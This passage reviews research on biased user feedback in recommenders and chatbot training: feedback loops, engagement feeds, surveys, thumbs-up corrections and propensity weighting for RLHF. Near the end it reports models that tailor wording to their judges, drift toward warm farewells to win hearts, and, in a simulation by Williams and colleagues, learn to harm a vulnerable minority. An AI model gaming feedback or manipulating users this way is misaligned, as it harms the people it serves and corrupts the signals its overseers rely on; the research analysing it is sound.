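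To measure how alike people's choices became, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the recommender considered most similar and calculated

overlap = number of items both users picked / number of items either user picked

If two people each pick ten items and four of them are the same, their overlap is 4/16, or 0.25. Some overlap is desirable, because people with similar tastes should like many of the same things. The researchers therefore compared users' overlap with what the same users would have under an ideal recommender, which ranks items by how much each user will actually enjoy them.

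Chaney and colleagues tested four common kinds of recommender, which rank items by popularity, match items' attributes to users, follow the choices of a user's friends, or look for patterns across everyone's choices. When they trained a recommender only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. With retraining every round, overlap stayed above the ideal level for all four kinds, and further rounds raised it without a matching gain in enjoyment. Users who lost the most enjoyment compared with the ideal generally had the most excess overlap. The researchers suggest that people with unusual tastes may suffer most, because the recommender models their preferences poorly.

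This result depends on several assumptions. Users in the simulation give great weight to position, so the ranking can override a strong preference. On average they already know 98% of how much they will enjoy an item, so recommendations can add little to what they know. A real service can introduce people to music they would never have found, a benefit the simulation mostly excludes. The simulated users also can't leave, search for something else or skip a round.

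The comparison between training once and training repeatedly is also partly confounded. The recommender that trained once learned from 50 rounds of start-up data, while the other had only ten rounds before its own rankings began to influence users. A recommender that trains once can't recommend items that arrive later, so its influence may fade because users have already picked the best of the old ones. Starting both with the same data and letting both rank new items would show how much of the difference comes from retraining.

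In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could both reduce excess overlap and increase enjoyment. They advise companies to at least record both what they recommended and what people chose, because without that record nobody can later separate the influence of the recommendations from that of people's own preferences.

### How much people choose for themselves

Real users also subscribe to channels, follow accounts and arrive through links from other sites. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that people often reached extreme political channels on YouTube through subscriptions and outside links, although critics had long suspected that the site's recommendations led them there step by step. Watching such a channel may therefore reflect a deliberate choice.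 A feedback loop is still possible, since people may subscribe to a channel because the site once recommended it, so a record of what people watched can't show how much the recommender contributed.

To separate these influences on Twitter (now X), Milli and colleagues compared two feeds for the same users. The default feed ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as whether a user would reply, retweet or linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. The chronological feed showed the latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets from each feed for 806 American users. They showed each user the tweets from both feeds in random order and asked about the emotions in each tweet, its politics and whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

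The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. All the differences are statistically significant.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
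| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a tweet from the engagement feed expressed more anger than one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time. Since both feeds belonged to the same person, the accounts people chose to follow can't fully explain the extra anger.

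Users slightly preferred the engagement feed's tweets overall, and its ranking served them worse only on political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement feed. A company that measured only time and clicks would not see that users were dissatisfied with the political tweets.

### A feed built from what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user. They scored every tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly 20 tweets they had collected. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed.

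But nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. The new feed also contained fewer tweets from the other side, and it didn't significantly change how readers felt about their opponents. People's considered preferences can therefore be partisan too. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. That rule adds a judgment about what is good for society that the users' answers did not supply.

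The third feed drew on only about 20 tweets, half of them selected for engagement, so it might not resemble one that Twitter could build. For example, some users might welcome polite tweets from political opponents, but there may have been none among their 20. Raters who compare a few answers from a language model can likewise choose only from what they are shown.

Another difficulty is that the same person judged both how hostile a tweet was and whether it was welcome, and someone who dislikes a tweet may also see more anger in it. Milli and colleagues got similar results when GPT-4 labeled the tweets' content, which makes this explanation less likely for the content ratings, but that check doesn't cover readers' reports of their own feelings. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

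The study covers single visits, so it can't show whether the feed changed anyone's views. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues (2023), which found no significant effect of ranking algorithms on political hostility over up to three months. That experiment couldn't measure whether people slowly learn to post whatever the algorithm rewards, which would change the chronological feed as well.

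### Asking users directly

Few users press buttons such as "not interested", so platforms rarely know which posts people say they want. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) describe in *USM* how TikTok, where they work, uses surveys to fill this gap. They worry that a system trained mostly on positive reactions will favour short-term engagement and eventually drive people away. Likes and viewing time also don't show why someone disliked a video.

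TikTok places two kinds of survey between videos. One asks whether the user liked a recent video. The other asks whether a video was suitable for the platform and, if not, what was wrong with it, with options such as "sexually suggestive", "hateful" and "uninteresting". Since the company can survey people about only a tiny share of the videos they watch, it trains a model to predict the answers for the rest. The predictions then enter the ranking:

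score of a video = sum of (weight × predicted survey answer) + scores for likes, shares and other reactions

The company chooses the weights, so adding a survey doesn't settle how much users' stated views should count against their behaviour.

Survey responses are also self-selected, because some people are much more willing to answer than others. Yu and colleagues call this response bias.

To correct this, TikTok trains a second model to predict whether a user will answer, based largely on how many surveys they have answered before. TikTok then divides each answer by that user's predicted chance of answering.

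If annoyed users are more likely to fill in a survey than contented users with the same history, the answers are missing not at random, and the correction will leave some of the error in place. Yu and colleagues also mention exposure bias, which arises because so few videos get a survey, but they describe a correction only for response bias.

The researchers measured the model's accuracy by how often it scored a case where the user chose a particular answer higher than one where the user didn't. Guessing would give 50%. Correcting for response bias raised accuracy from 74.2% to 76.6% for the satisfaction survey and from 78.5% to 79.6% for the suitability survey. But after they improved the model's design, the correction hardly changed the satisfaction figure (77.20% to 77.22%).

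This measure covers only people who answered, so it provides little information about those who didn't. Yu and colleagues also checked whether the model predicted reports and dislikes, which every user can submit at any time. On that check, adding the correction to the improved design raised accuracy for the suitability survey from 70.0% to 70.5%.

In live A/B tests of the correction, the share of survey answers calling a video inappropriate fell by 3.5%, and the share calling one sexual fell by 1.4%. After TikTok launched the survey model, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and "inappropriate" answers by 2.06%. Reports and dislikes are useful evidence because they don't depend on who fills in a survey. The drops are small, though, and people who dislike a video can swipe past it without reporting it or marking it as disliked.

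TikTok values its satisfaction survey partly because the share of people who say they liked a video rises and falls with the number of daily users. The researchers say the surveys produced significant gains in daily users, but the only retention figure they give is a 0.01% increase, which came from the improved model design. They also acknowledge that some people answer at random. Weighting by the chance of a reply doesn't remove these answers, and it can give them more influence when they come from someone who rarely responds.

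## Correcting thumbs-up data with methods from search and recommendation

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, and 830 of them satisfy the user. If 1% of satisfied users press thumbs-up and 10% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, the company receives about 8 thumbs-up and 17 thumbs-down. About 33% of the feedback is positive, although 83% of the answers satisfied the user.

A company that knew the two response rates could undo the error with the division that search engines apply to clicks. Before rounding, the expected counts are 8.3 and 17. Dividing 8.3 by 0.01 gives 830 satisfied users, and dividing 17 by 0.10 gives 170 dissatisfied ones. The ratio of the two rates would be enough:

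true odds of a good answer = (thumbs-up / thumbs-down) × (response rate of dissatisfied users / response rate of satisfied users)

Here that is 0.49 × 10, or odds of about 4.9 to 1, which is 83%.

The difficulty is that thumbs alone can't reveal the response rates. Every row of this table produces the same 8 thumbs-up and 17 thumbs-down.

| Share of answers that are good | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond |
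|---|---|---|
| 33% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| 83% | 1% | 10% |
| 95% | 0.9% | 34% |

The company has two counts to estimate three unknowns from. Ten times as much feedback would give it 83 thumbs-up and 170 thumbs-down, which would fit all four rows equally well.

### Cisco's correction

The example resembles a real product that two Cisco researchers, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), describe in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. Raw feedback on the product suggested that 34% of answers were good, while the "recovered true quality" was 83%. The word "recovered" suggests that the 83% figure also came from a statistical correction, so it may not be an independent check.

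Their method begins by sorting conversations into topics. Software turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups prompts with similar numbers. The method estimates quality within each topic and combines the results:

overall quality = sum over topics of (topic's share of all conversations × share of good answers in the topic)

Suppose 80% of conversations are about writing, where 90% of answers are good, and 20% are about coding, where 50% are good. Overall, 82% of answers are good. If coders respond five times as often as writers, the plain average of the feedback is 68%. Weighting each topic by its share of conversations brings the average back to 82%.

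This doesn't help when dissatisfied users respond more often than satisfied ones within the same topic. To handle that case, Morandi and Viswanathan add outside knowledge about how people use feedback buttons. They assume that around 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to do so. Both figures can vary between topics, and the assumptions are loose, with typical ranges of 4% to 11% and 1.4 to 4.6 times. A Bayesian model combines these assumptions with the counts to produce a range of plausible values for quality.

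They tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts and AI-written answers that GPT-4 has scored. They counted answers that scored 7 or more out of 10 as good, hid these labels, and simulated users who responded at different rates. The table shows how many percentage points each estimate was from the true share of good answers. The first column gives the largest ratio between dissatisfied and satisfied users' response rates that the simulation allowed in any topic.

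| Largest response ratio | Plain average | Topic weighting only | Topic weighting and outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 to 1 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 to 1 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 to 1 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

The full method was off by 4 to 13 points. The abstract gives the plain average's error as 25 to 43 points, but the errors in the detailed results start at 2.5 points. At the 10-to-1 setting, four Bayesian versions without the outside knowledge were off by 22 to 33 points. One of them allowed response rates to differ but assumed the same rates in every topic, and it estimated 85% when the truth was 62%.

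The outside knowledge was unusually accurate in the simulation because Morandi and Viswanathan drew satisfied users' response rates uniformly from 2% to 12%, so the average was exactly the 7% that their method assumed. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the method's assumption that their rates differ made its estimate worse than the plain average.

For a new product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating the response rates from the company's own feedback counts by assuming that about half the answers are good. In the opening example, where 0.83% of answers get a thumbs-up, this would imply that 1.66% of satisfied users respond, and dissatisfied users would seem about twice as likely to do so. But putting these rates back into the correction gives a quality of 50%, whatever the true quality, because the rates were calculated from that assumption. Morandi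 and Viswanathan reply that their loose ranges allow for this, and that a quality between 30% and 70% covers any reasonable commercial product. However, they report a quality of 83% for a real product, which is outside that range.

The results are also imprecise. In 50 repeated simulations at the 10-to-1 setting, the 95% interval always contained the true value but was typically 40 percentage points wide. In the main run it ran from 38% to 72%, too wide to show whether a new version of a chatbot is better than the last. The simulated users also left feedback on 17% of answers, while Morandi and Viswanathan put the rate in real products at 0.5% to 5%. The researchers left out 49% of the answers because the software could not assign them to a topic.

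### Asking users at random

A better source of outside knowledge would be a sample that doesn't depend on who chooses to respond. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest checking the estimate against a small set of conversations that people have judged. A company can also survey randomly chosen users. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, sometimes shows the question "How is Claude doing this session?" According to brewpirate's *Telemetry / Misc*, an unofficial guide to the tool's settings, one setting controls the probability that this survey appears in an eligible session, which can be set to 0.05, for example.

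The company then knows each user's chance of being asked, but people can still dismiss the question. Suppose it asks the users who received the 1,000 answers in the opening example, and 30% of satisfied users and 45% of dissatisfied ones reply. About 77% of the replies would be positive, which is 6 points too low, compared with 50 points for the thumbs. The company could also use the survey result to estimate how often satisfied and dissatisfied users click the ordinary thumbs, then use those rates to correct the thumbs data between surveys for as long as users' habits stay the same.

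Anthropic's documentation says that answering the survey records only the rating. That is enough to track satisfaction, but training a reward model also requires the rated answer.

### Errors that affect training

Morandi and Viswanathan estimate what share of answers are good, and they train no model. For training, some of the bias they correct may be harmless. If a reward model learns to predict whether a recorded thumb points up or down, then

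log-odds of a recorded thumbs-up = log-odds that the answer is good + ln(response rate of satisfied users / response rate of dissatisfied users)

In the opening example, the last term is ln(0.1), or about −2.3. If this term is the same for every answer to a prompt, it lowers all their scores equally, which has no effect on the trained model because RLHF compares answers to the same prompt. So the company could be wrong by 50 points about its chatbot's quality and still train it in the right direction.

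The bias does harm when response rates depend on the answer itself. Suppose two answers are equally good, but 1% of satisfied users respond to the plain one and 3% to the one with a warm farewell. The warm answer's odds of a recorded thumbs-up are then three times as high. With β at 0.1, ideal training raises that factor to the tenth power, which multiplies the warm answer's probability relative to the plain one by about 59,000. Meta's experiment with hearts went wrong in a similar way, because users tended to send them at goodbyes. A correction for training therefore needs a propensity for each answer, not just an average for each topic.

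### Training on copies and clicks

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates such propensities. Several of the researchers work at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. They study actions that users take for their own purposes, such as copying an answer. Someone may copy a useful fact into a document but would rarely copy a pleasant reply in casual conversation. Not copying an answer is therefore ambiguous, like not clicking on a search result.

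In their model, a user copies an answer only if the user both likes it and is in a situation where people act on answers they like. One part of the system estimates y, the chance that the user likes the answer, and another estimates t, the chance that the user would act. For an answer that nobody copied,

P(the user liked it anyway) = y(1 − t) / (1 − yt)

Suppose y is 80%. In a casual chat where t is 10%, an answer the user didn't copy has a 78% chance of having been welcome. In a factual conversation where t is 90%, the chance falls to 29%. Training alternates between calculating these chances and using them to improve both parts of the system.

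Wang and colleagues tested their method on three public datasets with explicit ratings. They hid the ratings and simulated copies from them, then checked how well each reward model predicted the original ratings. The table gives R², the share of the variation in those ratings that the model explains.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every missing copy as a dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
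| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best competing method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Ordinary propensity weighting helped little because it still treated uncopied answers as disliked. The best competing methods allow for answers that users liked but didn't copy, but most of them assume that every uncopied answer is equally likely to have been liked. Estimating that likelihood separately for each answer added 0.03 to 0.05.

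The researchers also used the reward models to train two small Qwen models to be safer. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the results. On HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, one of the Qwen models scored 0.93 when trained with their reward, 0.91 with the best competing reward, and 0.84 with the reward that treated missing copies as dislikes.

Their proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the estimated chances are correct, but estimating them is the hard part. If users copy 8% of one kind of answer, they may like 80% of those answers and copy a tenth of the ones they like, or like 10% and copy 80% of those. Copies alone can't distinguish the two cases, just as thumbs couldn't in the opening example. The simulation also uses generous feedback rates. Even in its sparsest version, 10% of liked answers led to a copy, whereas only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages get a heart. Real users might also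 copy a bad answer, for instance to show a colleague the mistake. Wang and colleagues leave this kind of noisy positive feedback to later work.

### Weighting raters to match a population

Pollsters have long corrected for unrepresentative samples by giving each respondent a weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) applied this to raters. They took 3,000 tweets that people had labelled as offensive or not and simulated two equally common types of rater, one more easily offended than the other. They then skewed the pool so that the more easily offended type supplied only three of every nine labels, and corrected for this by counting each of those three labels twice.

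A text classifier trained on the corrected labels was about as good as one trained on a balanced pool at estimating what share of raters would find a tweet offensive. Its accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts hardly changed, because a modest shift in that share rarely changes which side has the majority. A small error in the share matters more for RLHF than for a simple filter, since training can amplify it. For hate speech, which was rarer, the correction brought no clear gain except on ambiguous tweets.

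Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used direct preference optimisation to train Llama models on reweighted PRISM ratings, which came from real people. Sortition means choosing a panel by lottery, as some citizens' assemblies do. One version used a panel of 145 raters that roughly matched American adults on seven traits, including religion, education and age. Another kept all 1,394 raters but weighted each by their chance of being drawn. GPT-5.2 then judged the models' answers against the public constitution from the Anthropic study.

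For the 8-billion-parameter model, the judge preferred the weighted version to one trained on everybody's unweighted ratings 52.0% of the time, and it preferred the panel's version 61.8% of the time. The gain from weighting is small, and some of it may not come from demographics, because the weighted version also stopped people who supplied many comparisons from counting more than others.

The panel's larger gain is harder to explain. Sana and colleagues prove that weighting everyone gives the same training objective as averaging over all the panels the lottery could draw. If representation were the main cause, the two versions should have done about equally well. But every model received the same number of training updates, so the panel's 5,737 comparisons were each used about 20 times and the full set of 57,750 only twice. A third version, trained on PRISM's representative American subset,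 used each of its comparisons about 12 times and came second. Sana and colleagues retrained the two models with small datasets for fewer steps, which narrowed the gaps slightly but didn't change the order. Their main comparison doesn't include a random panel of 145 people, which would show how much of the gain came from matching the population. Only 56 of the panel's members were in the US part of PRISM.

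Weighting can also make estimates much worse. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) estimated the average rating of a chatbot's answers when both the raters and the conversations differed from the ones they wanted to know about. On a 100-point scale, with conversations from PRISM, the plain average was off by 1.3 points and the propensity-weighted estimate by 25.5. The weights relied on a model's estimates of how typical each combination of rater and text was, and small errors in those estimates can produce very large weights. The formula also didn't rescale the weights to average 1, which may account for some of the error.

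Combining weights with predictions worked better:

estimate = average predicted rating in the target population + weighted average of (actual rating − predicted rating) in the sample

This estimate was off by only 0.5 points. Good predictions keep the differences in the second term small, so poor weights do little damage, and good weights correct poor predictions. Guerdan and colleagues had GPT-5 play the raters in this test, but they found the same order with human safety ratings from another dataset. Like Morandi and Viswanathan, they estimated quality and did not train a chatbot. Their method also assumes that people who skip a rating would have judged the content the same way as similar people who give one. That assumption fails when dissatisfied users are more likely to press a button.

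### Comparing the three kinds of system

Search engines, recommenders and language models all learn from people who choose whether to react, but some of the resulting biases are worse in language models.

| Point of comparison | Search and recommendation | Language models | Bias in language models | Does the known remedy transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who responds | Clicks are common, ratings rarer | Very few users press a button | Stronger | Partly, with outside knowledge of response rates |
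| What people see | A ranked list or feed | Usually one answer, sometimes two or four | Weaker for position, stronger for missing alternatives | Random ordering does; weighting can't supply answers nobody saw |
| Chance of being shown | Engineers estimate it from logs or experiments | The model calculates it, but it is tiny | Similar | Partly, because weights become extreme |
| Where outputs come from | A fixed catalogue | The model writes them | Stronger | Partly, by generating varied answers |
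| Who shares the model | Recommendations differ between users | One model often serves everyone | Stronger | Yes, with small gains so far |
| How often it retrains | Often frequently | From hours to months | Weaker or similar | Partly, by collecting deliberately varied data |
| Adapting to the judge | The system selects existing items | The system can change its wording | Stronger | No |

Position bias is the easiest problem to fix. It doesn't arise when a site shows a single answer, and when a site shows two, it can put them in random order. The larger problem is that a user who sees only one answer can't say that another would have been better.

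A search company has to run experiments to learn how likely people are to see a result, but a language model calculates the probability of each word as it writes, so its developer can know exactly how likely it was to give a particular answer. In principle, the developer could use feedback on an old model to train a new one by weighting each answer by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. But if the new model makes each word of a 200-word answer just 5% more likely, the answer's weight is about 17,000. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in recommendation.

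*Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reduces such weights by pooling feedback on similar sentences. Its system learns which of 1,000 keywords to add to a prompt so that a language model, itself unchanged, writes film descriptions a given user will like. Ordinary weighting treats each keyword separately, even when two lead to nearly the same description. In a simpler simulation with 1,000 options, pooling did better with 500 records than the other methods did with 8,000. For the film descriptions, it improved predicted ratings about five times as much on average as the alternatives. A model trained on film ratings supplied the feedback in that test, so real readers might react differently.

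Random sampling is simple with a fixed catalogue, as in the Yahoo study of randomly chosen songs. It is impractical with all possible answers to a question, since nearly all of them would be gibberish. The nearest substitute is to ask the model for several different answers at once, as Zhang and colleagues did. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) recommends going further and controlling the factors that might explain people's preferences. For example, a developer could vary an answer's warmth while keeping its content the same, to see whether users reward the warmth or the content.

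The mix of raters also matters more when everyone shares one model. A film service whose users are mostly horror fans can still recommend romances to the few who like them. A chatbot that has no information about its users gives them all the same kind of answer, so the largest group of raters can determine what everyone gets. Weighting the feedback can change which group has that influence, but everyone still gets the same kind of answer.

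Frequent retraining removes the bias that comes from using feedback on older models, but it strengthens the bias that arises because each model determines which outputs users can rate. Cursor's training method for code suggestions works only with feedback on the current model, so the company needs fresh data after every update. Releasing a new version and collecting that data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Using fresh data avoids the huge weights that old feedback would need, but it creates a loop in which each version shapes the feedback used to train the next. A company that retrains a chatbot every few months has a slower loop. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) lists collecting random data as one way to break such a loop in recommenders. A chatbot company could reserve a small share of conversations for deliberately varied answers, though some users would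 get worse ones.

None of these corrections deals with a model that changes its wording to suit the person judging it. Weighting is meant to recover the ratings that silent users would have given. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, every user gave a rating, so weighting by the propensity to rate would have had nothing to correct, but the model still learned to harm the vulnerable minority.
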